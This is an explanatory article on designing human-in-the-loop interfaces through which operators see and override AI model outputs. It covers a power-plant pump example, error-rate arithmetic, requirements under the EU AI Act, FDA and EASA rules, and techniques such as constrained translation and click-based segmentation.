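# Human-in-the-loop interfaces for showing model behaviour and capturing operator input

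## What these interfaces do

A human-in-the-loop interface is the set of displays and controls that a person uses at work to see what an artificial intelligence (AI) model is doing and to change what it does in the current case. Radiologists use one to review the marks a model has placed on a scan, and programmers use one to approve or refuse the commands a coding assistant proposes. The subject draws on control engineering, psychology and machine learning, which often use the same words for different things, so the basic terms need defining first.

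Here, a model is a program whose behaviour comes from data rather than hand-written rules. Developers train it with an algorithm that adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs fit a set of examples. In inference, the trained model takes a new input and computes an output, such as a diagnosis, a probability or a paragraph of text. The operator is the person who uses or supervises the model in a particular job and can affect its output. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) reports that operators in an industrial control room typically monitor the process, manage alarms, diagnose faults and carry out control actions, so a model's output is one of many things they deal with. The application context is everything around that output: the task, the documents and screens, the time available and the consequences of a mistake.

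### A pump that may fail

For example, a model in a power plant might read the motor current, bearing temperature and vibration of each of several cooling-water pumps. During a night shift, a warning appears on the screen that pump 3 has an 80% probability of failing within ten days. The operator can accept the warning, start the standby pump and order a repair, or reject it and leave pump 3 running. They can also adjust it, for instance by marking one sensor as faulty and having the model recompute, or by keeping the diagnosis and changing the repair date. A needless repair wastes money and may reduce output, while a failure that nobody prepared for can stop the plant. The operator may also know something that isn't in the model's input, such as that a technician replaced the vibration sensor that afternoon.

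An intervention is any operator action that changes what the model does or what follows from its output, for one case or for a limited time. An override is an intervention that replaces or rejects the output, such as rejecting a warning. Marking a sensor as faulty is an intervention but not an override, because the model still produces the answer.

*Demonstration and Evaluation of Explainable and Trustworthy Predictive Technology for Condition-based Maintenance* (Walker, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes software from Idaho National Laboratory that diagnoses faults in a nuclear plant's circulating water pumps for a maintenance engineer to verify. Three models of different types each give a diagnosis with a confidence figure, and the majority decides. In two of the four test cases shown, all three models agreed and were right. In the third, two models correctly found a fault in the pump's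 diffuser, but the other diagnosed fouling by river debris. The engineer could look into the disagreement by comparing the current temperatures with the plant's history. In the fourth, the majority was wrong because two models missed fouling that the other had identified with high confidence. Four cases are too few to establish an error rate, but they illustrate why the engineer is needed, because a display that gave only the majority's verdict would have hidden the one correct diagnosis in the fourth case.

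### Changing a case and changing the model

Rejecting tonight's warning affects what happens tonight but doesn't change the model. Much of the literature labelled "human in the loop" is instead about people helping to train models. In *A Survey of Human-in-the-Loop for Machine Learning*, Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2021) describe the aim as training an accurate prediction model at minimum cost with the help of human knowledge, and in much of the work they review, people prepare and label data. *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017) gives the everyday example of marking an email as spam, which helps to train the filter. At the plant, an engineer does this kind of work when going through years of old vibration recordings and labelling each one "healthy" or "failing". The labels may improve the model a great deal, but the engineer isn't making decisions about any pump that is running now.

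Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, advise anyone who encounters the phrase "human in the loop" to ask whether the person acts during training or during inference. They reason that designers do not build learning loops for oversight, so a person's presence in one gives no assurance about the finished system's decisions.

A single click can both override the model and help train it. If the plant stores the operator's rejection and the developer later retrains the model on it, the click settles one case immediately and slightly shifts many later ones. The interface needs to keep these effects separate, because a reason that holds for one night, such as a new sensor that hasn't been calibrated, may be a bad basis for retraining. Some corrections fall between an override and training. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026) describes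 a method that lets quality engineers correct a detector already in service by editing its memory bank, the stored representation of what is normal. The edit involves no retraining but can also affect later items, so its consequences are closer to those of training than to those of an override. A mistaken edit can do harm well beyond the case that prompted it.

### The loop in four stages

An operator influences inference in four stages: the system shows something, the operator judges it, the operator acts, and the system shows the changed output. For pump 3, the screen shows the warning beside the sensor curves. The operator compares the two, remembers that the sensor is new and marks it as faulty. The model then recomputes without that sensor, and the screen shows the new probability and a note that the sensor is out of use.

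If the first stage fails, the operator has no basis for judgement. An operator who sees only "pump 3: fault" can either trust the model or ignore it. Walker and colleagues asked plant staff what their display lacked. The most common answer was that nothing was missing, but three comments were requests for a comparison between the current and desired states, and two were requests for an estimate of the time left before failure, which the software did not give. Without that estimate, an operator can agree that a pump is faulty and still not know whether the repair can wait.

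The second stage fails when the operator responds without judging, even if the screen and the button work well. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people who supervise agents (systems in which a model uses tools to carry out a task in many steps) stop paying close attention to what they approve after approving one request after another. The plant's log would show an operator's name beside every decision whether or not the operator had judged it.

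Failure at the third stage is easier to overlook because the operator does act, but the action has no effect on the process. *OperAItor* (2026), which describes an AI framework for running chemical processes, gives pump-trip alarms the highest priority, but acknowledging an alarm neither changes the state of the process nor clears a protective interlock. This is the right design, because an acknowledgement is meant to record that somebody has seen the alarm. The problem arises if the operator thinks that acknowledging an alarm controls the process, or if a manager counts acknowledgements as evidence of human influence.

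At the fourth stage, the change has taken effect but does not remain visible. The *Human-system Interface Style Guide for ACORN Control System* (2026) describes a particle accelerator where operators bypass some alarms to suit the current experiment and have to remember which ones. Some keep personal lists. One operator forgot about a bypassed alarm and remembered only on noticing that the system was behaving irregularly. Such a lapse can cause a minor delay or, in more extreme cases, beam failure. The guide recommends customisable alarms so that the system keeps track of the special conditions. Without a lasting display of the change, operators lose the chance to correct their own mistakes, and the next shift takes over without knowing about the changed setting.

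Wilson and colleagues object to the word "loop". The engineer Thomas Sheridan drew such diagrams for robotic systems, in which information flows from sensors to a controller and instructions flow back to motors, forming a loop. A system that scores loan applications has no such path, and a person who is "kept in the loop" about its scores may only be receiving information. The criticism fairly describes many products, but it is more useful to designers as a test. An interface that provides only the first two stages fails it, because it informs its operator but gives them no influence.

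Even where the return path exists, it can be slow or incomplete. If the operator lowers the load on pump 3, the vibration curve will respond within minutes. If they reject the warning, it may take ten days to find out whether it was right. If they accept it and a crew replaces the bearing, the staff may never learn whether the pump would have failed, unless somebody examines the old part.

### Three origins of the term

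Mitchell and colleagues trace the term "human in the loop" to three fields. In aviation, the person must prevent unintended harm; in autonomous weapons, the person must authorise consequential actions; and in machine learning, the person's responses help train the model further.

Human-in-the-loop interfaces in aviation developed alongside the study of supervisory control. *Society-in-the-Loop* quotes Sheridan's definition, in which operators are "intermittently programming and continually receiving information from a computer" that runs the process itself. A pilot using autopilot, for example, watches, adjusts and takes over when necessary. The interface has to keep the operator up to date on the process during long periods when they do nothing, and let them take over quickly.

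For weapons, the main issue is permission. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020), which examines United States rules, distinguishes the control that designers build in beforehand from "finger on the button" control, a person's ability to terminate an engagement. A weapons interface needs a clear point at which the operator decides, with the evidence in view and enough time to weigh it, and a stop command that works.

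Interfaces differ in what happens if the person does nothing. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) defines a human in the loop as someone whose contribution is needed for the process to yield any effective output, and a human on the loop as someone who can prevent or change an output that would otherwise go ahead. It compares the first to a gate and the second to a switch. If the operator of pump 3 has left the desk, a gate keeps the standby pump from starting until they return and confirm, while a switch lets the changeover begin after ten minutes unless somebody cancels it. The choice depends partly on how much time there is to decide. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) recommends that a person approve separate decisions with long intervals between them, such as planning a trajectory, and supervise where they may not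 decide fast enough.

Interactive machine learning asks for something different again, namely good training input at little cost in human effort. An early example is Crayons, a tool that Jerry Fails and Dan Olsen presented in 2003. The user draws on an image to show which regions belong to a class, looks at how the classifier now divides the image, and draws again where it is wrong. Dudley and Kristensson (2018), in *A Review of User Interface Design for Interactive Machine Learning*, call this a tight loop of "set-and-check" and identify four components that an interface for it typically needs:

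- sample review, which presents individual outputs so that the user can assess them;
- feedback assignment, through which the user corrects labels, selects features or creates new examples;
- model inspection, which gives a view of the model's quality as a whole;
- task overview, which shows how far the work has come and whether more of it is worth the effort.

*Cross-lingual German Biomedical Information Extraction* (Liang, Hartmann and Sonntag, 2023) describes a planned tool for labelling medical terms in German clinical notes. The annotator would see the model's labels with an explanation, correct them and mark the words that justify the correction, check accuracy scores, and receive guidance on when to stop.

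This early list of interface components applies only partly to the pump. Sample review becomes the warning and its evidence, and model inspection becomes the record of earlier warnings on similar pumps. Feedback assignment has to become a set of controls that act on the present case. Task overview has to show which other alarms are waiting and how long each can wait, because an operator has no training to finish. The four components don't cover whether the operator has the authority to stop a pump or whether the command has reached it.

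The three lineages can also have conflicting requirements for the same screen. A developer who wants training data would like quick answers in a uniform format, but an operator deciding whether to shut down equipment needs to answer more slowly, and the supervisor of a whole plant may be better off if the question does not interrupt them at all.

### Terms for judging the operator's influence

| Term | Meaning | At pump 3 |
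|---|---|---|
| Situation awareness | Perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next | The operator sees the bearing temperature rising, recognises wear and expects trouble before the weekend |
| Automation bias | The tendency to favour an automated suggestion over contrary evidence | A handheld meter shows normal vibration, and the operator still leans towards the warning |
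| Over-reliance | Accepting a model's output when it is wrong | The operator takes a healthy pump out of service because of a false warning |
| Catch rate | The share of the model's errors that the operator overrides | The model is wrong 20 times and the operator overrides 12 of those outputs: 60% |
| False-override rate | The share of the model's correct outputs that the operator overrides | The model is right 80 times and the operator overrides 8 of those outputs: 10% |

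Automation bias is a disposition that can lead to over-reliance, but an operator without it will still over-rely on the model if the screen doesn't show the evidence or time runs out. Operators find it harder to maintain situation awareness the less they have to do, which is part of what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. Situation awareness matters most when the model fails to warn the operator, because no alarm prompts them to question a wrong output such as "Pump 3 is healthy".

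The last two rates mean little apart. An operator who rejects everything has a catch rate of 100% and is useless. Suppose that the model has only two possible answers, so that every override turns a wrong answer into a right one or the reverse. If the model's error rate is *e*, the catch rate *c* and the false-override rate *f*, the share of wrong final decisions is

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*.

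With the figures in the table, the formula gives an error rate of 0.08 + 0.08, or 16%, against 20% for the model alone, so the operator helps. If the plant installs a better model that errs only 5% of the time, and the operator's two rates stay the same, the combined error rate is 0.02 + 0.095, or 11.5%, more than twice that of the new model alone. A review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, cited by Wilson and colleagues, found a similar pattern. Overall, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, with losses where the AI outperformed the people and gains where it did not. The formula gives every mistake equal weight, but some mistakes cost a plant more than others. If an unexpected failure costs fifty times as much as a needless inspection, an operator who catches most of the failures the model misses may be well worth having, even if they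 add a few needless inspections.

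## Setting requirements from the operator's task and the law

An operator improves on the model only in decisions where they know or notice something it misses and have the means and time to act on it. Designers can identify these decisions before they create any screens by listing every decision the operator makes while viewing the model's output. For each decision, they record what information the operator has that the model lacks, what the operator must see and may change, how much time is available, and the consequences of an error. They then turn each entry into a requirement with a pass-or-fail test.

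"Supervising the pumps" is too broad a task to set requirements from, because it covers several decisions with different deadlines and information needs. The warning about pump 3 leads to at least three of these decisions, listed below with invented circumstances and times.

| | Is the warning sound? | Should the standby pump start tonight? | When should the repair take place? |
|---|---|---|---|
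| The operator knows, and the model doesn't | A technician replaced the vibration sensor this afternoon | The standby pump leaked during its last test | The spare bearing arrives on Thursday |
| The operator must see | Each sensor's curve and installation date | The load on each pump, and the cooling that would remain if pump 3 stopped | The estimated time to failure, with its range |
| The operator may change | Which sensors the model uses; whether the warning stands | Whether and when the changeover happens | The repair date |
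| Time available | 10 minutes | 30 minutes | Until the end of the shift |
| Cost of an error | A missed failure or a needless repair | Loss of cooling | Lost output, or a failure before the repair |
| Requirement | Within 5 seconds of the operator marking a sensor as faulty, the screen shows a probability computed without it | Cancelling at any point in the changeover leaves at least one pump running | A new repair date reaches the maintenance schedule within 1 minute, and the diagnosis stays on the screen |

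A tester can mark a sensor as faulty, start a stopwatch and see whether a new probability appears. A tester cannot check a requirement such as "the operator shall have meaningful control of pump alarms", so any product would meet it. The table lists one requirement per decision to keep it short, but most of its cells could become requirements. For example, the installation date becomes "the warning screen shows the installation date of every sensor that contributed to the warning, without scrolling".

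The row on what the operator must see records an information need, the term Theis, Jentzsch and colleagues (2023) use in *Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work* for the gap between what a person knows and what they must know to reach a goal. The row above it is the hardest to fill in without talking to operators. Operators may struggle to list what they know when a designer asks them directly, but they can often describe the last time they disagreed with an alarm and explain why.

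Some entries reveal a problem with the operator's role before anyone builds anything. If the first row is empty, the operator has only the information that the model has, and can help only by interpreting it better. The designer can give them an independent source, such as a handheld vibration meter, or take them out of that decision. If the operator isn't allowed to change anything, they can only watch. If checking the evidence takes fifteen minutes but the decision must be made in ten, no screen layout will make the review possible, so the plant needs an earlier warning or a safe automatic response.

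The times in the table are for a quiet night. During a grid disturbance that sets off forty alarms, ten minutes may shrink to one. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation directors, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency suggests that authorities ask applicants whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations (EASA, 2026). A designer should fill in the table a second time for a disturbance and test the requirements under both conditions.

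### Requirements drawn from real work

The German Aerospace Center wants to develop an AI assistant for air traffic controllers, who already supervise automated systems under time pressure. To find out what the assistant should show them, Theis and colleagues reviewed earlier research on explanation and acceptance. They searched databases between August and October 2022, identified 521 records and examined 48 publications closely. They found that the main division was between developers, who need to know how a model works internally, and end users, who mostly want to know why it produced a particular result. Controllers are unusual end users because they know a great deal about traffic but usually little about machine learning. They need explanations in terms of their own work, such as routes, clearances and the positions and speeds of aircraft.

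Several of the findings could be used directly as requirements. People understand an explanation best when it contrasts the result with an alternative, so a controller might need to see why the system proposes a turn instead of a climb. The system should offer explanations at several levels of detail, since most methods for explaining a single output give far more than an end user wants. It should show them when the controller's workload is low and there is no conflict between aircraft to resolve. In studies cited in the review, domain experts expected a response time of three to four seconds.

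Needs also differ among people who deal with the same machine. In a study of autonomous ships that the review describes, engineers and expert users asked about the models and the training data. Operators and crew wanted to know the ship's current state and intentions, where its control ended and theirs began, and when to intervene. Passengers wanted confirmation that the ship could detect and avoid other objects. Only the operators and crew asked for the information that an interface for intervention must show, so a team that consulted mainly engineers would have missed it.

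Theis and colleagues interviewed no controllers themselves, and they present their requirements as a first step that each field still has to validate. They also treat acceptance as a goal, which needs caution when the operator's job is to catch errors. They report that people accept a system more readily when they learn that colleagues or other experts trust it. A vendor might want to display that message, but it doesn't help an operator decide whether a warning is wrong, and it may lead them to over-rely on the system. Information about the system's limits and possible failures is a better candidate for a requirement, because it helps the operator judge the warning and the review found that it also raises acceptance.

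*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2020) is a good example of what designers miss when they overlook the workplace. Emma Beede and colleagues interviewed staff and observed eye screening at eleven clinics in Thailand, where nurses photographed patients' retinas and a Google model graded the photographs for signs of diabetic eye disease. Many clinics had no properly darkened room, and the system rejected poor-quality photographs, which made up 21% of 1,838 images in the first six months. The study's protocol sent patients whose images were rejected to an eye specialist elsewhere, which could mean missing a day's work. Nurses were frustrated when they thought a referral was unnecessary, and some spent time trying to get a better picture. Slow internet connections added to the delays.

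The refusals had a sound technical reason, since a model that assesses blurred images will miss disease. But the designers had planned for photographs that met the model's standard, which the nurses could not always take. In the table's terms, the nurse knew about the lighting and the patient's journey but could change very little once the system had refused an image. A requirement for this decision might be that the nurse can send a refused image with a note to a specialist, who answers before the patient has to travel. The research team later made a similar change to its protocol and had specialists review such images before referring anyone.

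### Choosing between conflicting needs

Strict image standards protected the model's accuracy but burdened nurses and patients, and such conflicts are common when several groups have a stake in one interface. In *Towards Co-Designing a Continuous-Learning Human-AI Interface*, Daish, Micallef and colleagues (2024) plan for them in a tool to help police detect online grooming. Linguists began the project and supply expertise in how grooming works, machine-learning specialists build the model, and police staff will use the tool and send back corrections that the model learns from. The police have little time for researchers, so a designer who builds what the most available group asks for will tend to neglect the police.

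Their method has two phases of interviews. In the first, the researchers interview the linguists, then the machine-learning specialists, then the police. They ask police staff how they would expect to give the system feedback before showing them prototypes, so that the prototypes don't shape the answers. In the second phase, they take the differences back to the machine-learning specialists and then to the police, and interview both again to check that the differences have been resolved. The order is sensible, but the paper is a proposal and reports no interviews, so it offers no evidence that the groups would reach agreement.

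Interviews can reveal conflicts that the designer still has to resolve. At the power plant, the shift operator wants few interruptions, while the maintenance engineer wants to hear about every early sign of wear. The developer wants a structured reason for each rejected warning, to use in retraining. The designer can often satisfy all of them by handling their needs at different times or in different places. Early signs of wear can go to a daytime worklist, and the operator can tap a short reason at night and complete the record at the end of the shift.

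When separation is impossible, the person who has to act within the time limit should have priority on the live screen, and the rest should be allocated according to how much harm an error would cause. A reason form that adds forty seconds may be acceptable when the time limit is ten minutes, but it is not when the limit is one minute, however useful the data would be. The designer should also record whose request was rejected and why, because the choice may need revisiting after an incident.

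### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

A task analysis reflects what the people in the room care about. The law can add requirements on behalf of people who weren't there, such as a job applicant whom a model has rejected. In the European Union, the AI Act does this for systems that it classes as high-risk, and its Article 14 deals with human oversight. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the consolidated text as at 27 July 2026. Providers, who develop a system or have it developed and put it on the market, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, and the article expressly includes the human-machine interface. A provider can build the oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer (the organisation that uses it) to carry out, or do both. The people assigned to oversight must be able to do five things:

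- **(a) Understand and monitor.** They must understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations and be able to detect anomalies and unexpected performance. The pump operator might need to know that the training data contained no electrical faults, and to see when a reading falls outside the range of that data.
- **(b) Remain aware of automation bias.** This is a state of mind, so no button can supply it. A provider can support it through training and display, and can check the result with warnings that are deliberately wrong.
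- **(c) Interpret the output correctly.** The article mentions the available interpretation tools as something to take into account. An operator who reads "80% within ten days" as "the pump has eight days left" has misunderstood it.
- **(d) Decline to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output.** These actions come at different moments. The operator disregards the warning by leaving pump 3 running, overrides a proposed repair date by entering another, and reverses a changeover by putting pump 3 back into service. A "reject" button on the warning covers only the first.
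- **(e) Intervene or stop.** A stop button or similar procedure must bring the system to a halt in a safe state. If the operator presses stop after pump 3 has shut down and before the standby pump has started, freezing everything would leave the plant without cooling. The designer has to define the safe state for each stage of the process.

The article applies the whole list only "as appropriate and proportionate", and it requires measures that match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. A provider therefore has some freedom to decide how far each ability must go, and it can use the rows for time and cost of error to justify its decisions to an inspector. For remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd, the article requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before the deployer acts on it. This requirement does not apply in law enforcement,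 migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

None of this is binding yet. The Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The consolidated text marks no amendment to Article 14. According to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to systems under the product legislation in Annex I. A pump model could fall under Annex III if it serves as a safety component in the supply of electricity, while a tool that only helps to schedule maintenance may fall outside it.

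### The FDA and the basis for a recommendation

US federal law addresses the same problem by excluding some clinical decision support software from the definition of a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains which software qualifies. The current version, dated 29 January, replaced one issued three weeks earlier. To qualify, software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with recognised kinds of medical information, support a health professional with recommendations, and let that professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the recommendations. The guidance is non-binding, and hospitals may still use software that fails a criterion, but that software counts as a device.

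To help doctors independently review the software's recommendations, FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state the intended use, users and patients, and identify the input data and the quality they need. It should also describe in plain language how the developers built and validated the algorithm, with enough about the data and clinical studies for a doctor to judge whether they fit the patient. The output should include relevant facts about that patient and point out missing, corrupted or unexpected input values. It should present the most relevant information first, with more detail available as appropriate. FDA notes that some developers may need usability tests to find out whether their software meets the criterion for independent review.

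An interface for urgent decisions fails the criterion however good its display is, because FDA considers the professional unlikely to have enough time for a review. The guidance, transcribed by the consultancy Innolitics in *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), links this to automation bias. People under time pressure have less chance to consider other information and may follow wrong advice or fail to act because no prompt appeared.

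FDA's examples give some idea of where urgency begins. Software that estimates a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking status and routine results can fall outside device regulation if it meets the other conditions, but software that predicts an event within the next 24 hours can't. A tool that recommends care for chronic low back pain can also fall outside regulation, unlike one for acute back pain after an injury. However, FDA gives no general definition. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), which covers the earlier January version, notes that FDA moved the time limit from the third criterion to the fourth and left open which decisions count as time-critical. A developer can reduce the uncertainty by measuring how long clinicians take to review the basis of a recommendation and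 comparing that with the time the decision allows.

### EASA's proposals for aviation

European aviation rules are at an earlier stage. EASA classifies AI by the role people keep. Level 0 is automated handling of information with no link to a decision, and it needs no operator interface of the kind discussed here. At Level 1 the system assists a person's analysis or decision, and at Level 2 it decides or acts under human oversight. At Level 3 it may operate with little or no human intervention in real time.

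EASA wants a workable human role that covers training, responsibility, alerting, override and recovery, and it warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". Recovery should have its own line in a requirements table, because a pilot who overrides an automated manoeuvre must then return the aircraft to a stable path, perhaps without the system's help. Recovery is harder than the override itself, so the interface needs to keep giving the pilot information after it accepts the override.

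EASA's concept paper on machine learning, whose second issue dates from March 2024, gives more detailed guidance. Its human-factors chapter covers explanation during operation, human-AI teamwork, styles of interaction, and the management of errors and failures. EASA describes the second issue as a first set of usable objectives, not definitive guidance. In June 2026 the agency released a proposed third issue, which extends the guidance to Level 3, where the user may be remote or absent, and invited comments until 12 August. EASA (2026) calls it the last concept paper planned under its current roadmap.

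EASA also took a step towards regulation in November 2025, when it published NPA 2025-07, a notice with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. It presents the notice as a response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Unmanned Airspace reported that a second notice would follow in 2026 to add the general framework to the rules for particular parts of aviation. Designers can use this material to anticipate what EASA will ask for, but the proposals aren't settled law.

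### From a legal phrase to a measurement

None of these texts sets a threshold for compliance. Developers might claim that a help page meets the Article 14 duty to enable people "to correctly interpret" an output, so that duty is a good one to work through. The first step is to list the ways an operator could misread the screen. An operator could take "80% within ten days" to mean that the bearing is 80% worn, or that the model is right 80% of the time. They could also read the remaining 20% as the probability that the pump is healthy, but a damaged pump might last longer than ten days.

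The designer then writes a requirement that excludes those mistakes:

*After standard training, at least 90% of shift operators who see an unfamiliar warning can state correctly within two minutes which fault the model suspects, the probability of failure, the period it covers and any input that is missing or unreliable.*

To test it, the plant shows each operator a new case and counts an answer as correct only if all four parts are right. If the true success rate were only 90%, the chance of *n* independent operators all succeeding would be 0.9<sup>*n*</sup>, which first falls below 5% at *n* = 29. So 29 correct answers out of 29 would support the claim, at the usual 95% confidence level, that more than 90% of such operators can read the screen. To support the same claim with one mistake allowed, the plant needs 46 participants. Fourteen correct answers out of fourteen support only a rate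 above 80%. A plant with a small staff will have to accept the weaker claim or recruit operators from similar plants, because repeated answers from the same person aren't independent.

The designer chose the 90% figure and the two-minute limit, and a regulator could reject them, but they make the requirement definite enough to judge. Passing the test would show only that operators understand the warning. A separate test is needed to find out whether they override the warning when it is wrong.

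### Do people have the abilities that the law assumes?

Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, doubts that mandates for human oversight can work as legislators intend. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and argued that the evidence suggests people cannot do the oversight that the policies assign them. Because the policies assume they can, he argued, they make it easier for governments to adopt flawed algorithms and let agencies and vendors shift responsibility to the operator. Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review that justification before the agency went ahead.

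Green wrote about government algorithms, but his second criticism also applies to the incentives in the US and aviation rules. FDA exempts some software from device regulation partly because a professional can review its recommendations. EASA suggests that a tool may not need qualification, a formal demonstration that it is fit for use, if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. In both cases the human check justifies less scrutiny of the software. If the professional clicks through without checking, the patient or passenger loses both the human check and the scrutiny it replaced.

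A forum post, *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, criticises Article 14 more strongly, claiming that there is no evidence that oversight works. This is overstated, since Vaccaro and colleagues found gains where people outperformed the AI. The evidence supports a narrower objection, that legislators can't assume that oversight will help with every high-risk system.

One defence of the Act is that, besides requiring human oversight, Article 14 makes the provider responsible for a design that enables it and warns of automation bias. This answers the complaint about shifting blame better than the complaint about ability, because a person can know about automation bias and still be subject to it. The American and aviation regulators can reply differently, since they already accept that some reviews are unrealistic. FDA doesn't count on a professional's review in urgent decisions,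 and EASA wants authorities to ask whether the human role can work in abnormal conditions.

Measurable requirements can provide some of the evidence Green wants, provided the organisation is prepared to act when they aren't met. If trained operators still misread the pump warning after two redesigns, the plant shouldn't record their approval as a safeguard. It could start the standby pump automatically and leave operators the decisions they have shown they can make, such as when to schedule the repair.

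## Choosing where operator input enters the model's computation

Once the requirements state what the operator may change, the designer has to decide where the change enters the model's computation. An operator who knows that pump 3 has a loose vibration sensor could remove its reading from the input, set the cause of the vibration to "loose sensor" partway through the computation, raise the probability threshold for issuing a warning, or reject the finished warning. All four may suppress the same warning, but rejecting it leaves the model's other results from the bad reading unchanged, such as the repair date, while removing the reading changes those too. The entry point also affects how much work the operator has to do, how well they can predict the result, and whether the developer must rebuild the model.

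### The input and the instructions

The simplest way to influence a model is to change its input and run it again. An operator might remove a sensor reading, crop a photograph or rewrite the prompt, the text instructions given to a language model. Nearly every model accepts a new input, but it must also handle the kinds of input that operators will create. If the pump model was trained without missing readings, the software may fill the gap with a zero, which looks like a stopped pump. Developers can prevent this by hiding readings at random during training, so the model learns to estimate the risk from the remaining ones.

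Input edits are imprecise because the operator changes the input to affect the output, with a long computation in between. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) describes two ways to correct a model that looks for dots in images of skin. If the model reports dots on unmarked skin, the user can change that finding directly. If it misses some dots, the user can digitally enhance them until the model detects them. The enhancement may also alter other features the model relies on. The edited image no longer shows the skin as it was, so a clinic would have to keep it separate from the patient's record.

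Written instructions have a similar problem. *Steerable Chatbots* (Bo, Passarella-Ward and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a woman on a low income who writes "I want to treat myself!" when asking for a restaurant. The chatbot may suggest a Michelin-starred restaurant far outside her budget. To correct it, she has to work out how the chatbot interpreted her remark and then find words that produce a better interpretation.

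Changing the input can also replace parts of the output that the user wanted to keep. *Visual Interaction with Deep Learning Models through Collaborative Semantic Inference* (Gehrmann, Strobelt and colleagues, 2019) describes image generators that work from a layout of where the grass and sky should go. Editing the layout produces a completely new picture, so a user who likes most of the old one can't refine it.

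### Fixing some of the words

Most language models write a text piece by piece. At each step, the model computes a probability for the next word *y*<sub>*t*+1</sub> from the source text *x* and the words already written:

*p*(*y*<sub>*t*+1</sub> | *y*<sub>1</sub>, …, *y*<sub>*t*</sub>, *x*).

The formula works whether the model or a person wrote the earlier words, which makes interactive translation possible. Suppose a translator is translating "The pump failed because the bearing was worn" into German, and the model proposes "Die Pumpe fiel aus, weil das Lager verschlissen war". The translator wants to start with the cause, so types "Wegen" ("because of"). The software keeps that word and the model completes the sentence as "Wegen eines verschlissenen Lagers fiel die Pumpe aus", so one typed word changes the grammar of the whole sentence.

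A user can supply the opening words of a sentence and have the model continue from them. The model needs no retraining, but the software must support this kind of input. Gehrmann and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the techniques of older interactive translation systems, which assembled sentences from stored phrases, weren't possible with deep learning. Deep learning models can still complete a sentence from its first words, as the group's own summarisation tool does.

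Constraints on later words are harder to satisfy. If the translator fixes the last word, a model that writes from left to right has no direct way to choose earlier words that lead up to it. The software can generate many candidates and discard those that end differently, or the developer can train a model to fill gaps. Some constraints also require output that a model can't produce well. Gehrmann and colleagues found that their summariser often produced unreasonable text when they required long summaries, because its training data contained few summaries longer than three sentences. A mistaken beginning is also a risk, because if the translator types "Die Turbine" by accident, the model may continue with a fluent sentence about a turbine.

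### Clicks and scribbles on an image

In interactive segmentation, a person corrects a model's outline of an object by pointing at the mistakes. If the outline of a tumour on a scan leaves out the lower edge, the radiologist clicks on the missing part. If the outline includes healthy tissue, they click there with a second type of marker that means "outside". The software typically turns the clicks into an extra image layer that records their positions, and the model computes a new outline from the scan and that layer. The radiologist repeats this until the outline is good enough. The clicks affect only the outline of the current scan, whereas the drawings in Crayons trained its classifier.

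The developer has to build the extra layer into the model and train it to respond to clicks. Since real clicks are expensive to collect, a program can simulate them by comparing each trial outline with the correct one and clicking in the largest area where they differ. Radiologists don't know the correct outline in advance, and they may click a few pixels to the wrong side of a blurred edge, so a model that performs well with simulated clicks still needs testing with people.

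The main danger is that a correction also changes parts of the outline that were already right. A click on the lower edge can shift the upper edge, and the radiologist may not notice because they are looking at the place they clicked. The interface can reduce this risk by highlighting every part of the outline that moved and letting the radiologist lock the parts they have accepted.

Letting people select the parts of an image a model should focus on doesn't always improve their decisions. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier study in which people labelled images with a model's help. Those who could select regions were right 72.68% of the time, compared with 73.57% for those who saw fixed predictions. Participants often agreed with the model whether it was right or wrong. Selecting a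 region may change the model's computation, but it doesn't let the person specify what the model got wrong about that region.

### Hooks

To correct a misunderstanding directly, the operator needs access to something inside the computation. Gehrmann and colleagues distinguish three levels of connection between an interface and a model:

- **Passive observation.** The interface displays fixed information, such as a heat map over the parts of an image that affected the result. The user can only look.
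- **Interactive observation.** The user can also change the input or examine internal values to test an idea about how the model works. An earlier tool by the same group, Seq2Seq-Vis, lets users constrain a translation model to find which part of it caused an error.
- **Interactive collaboration.** The user can guide the model's internal steps towards a different output on the current case. Developers have to design the model and the interface together to make this possible.

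Interactive collaboration depends on a hook, an intermediate quantity in the model's computation that the operator can read and set. Gehrmann and colleagues compare it to the lever at a railway junction. An observer might predict a train's destination without seeing the lever, but the lever shows which track the train will take and lets someone change the route. A useful hook must make sense to a non-expert, match how the user thinks about the task and be easy to manipulate on screen.

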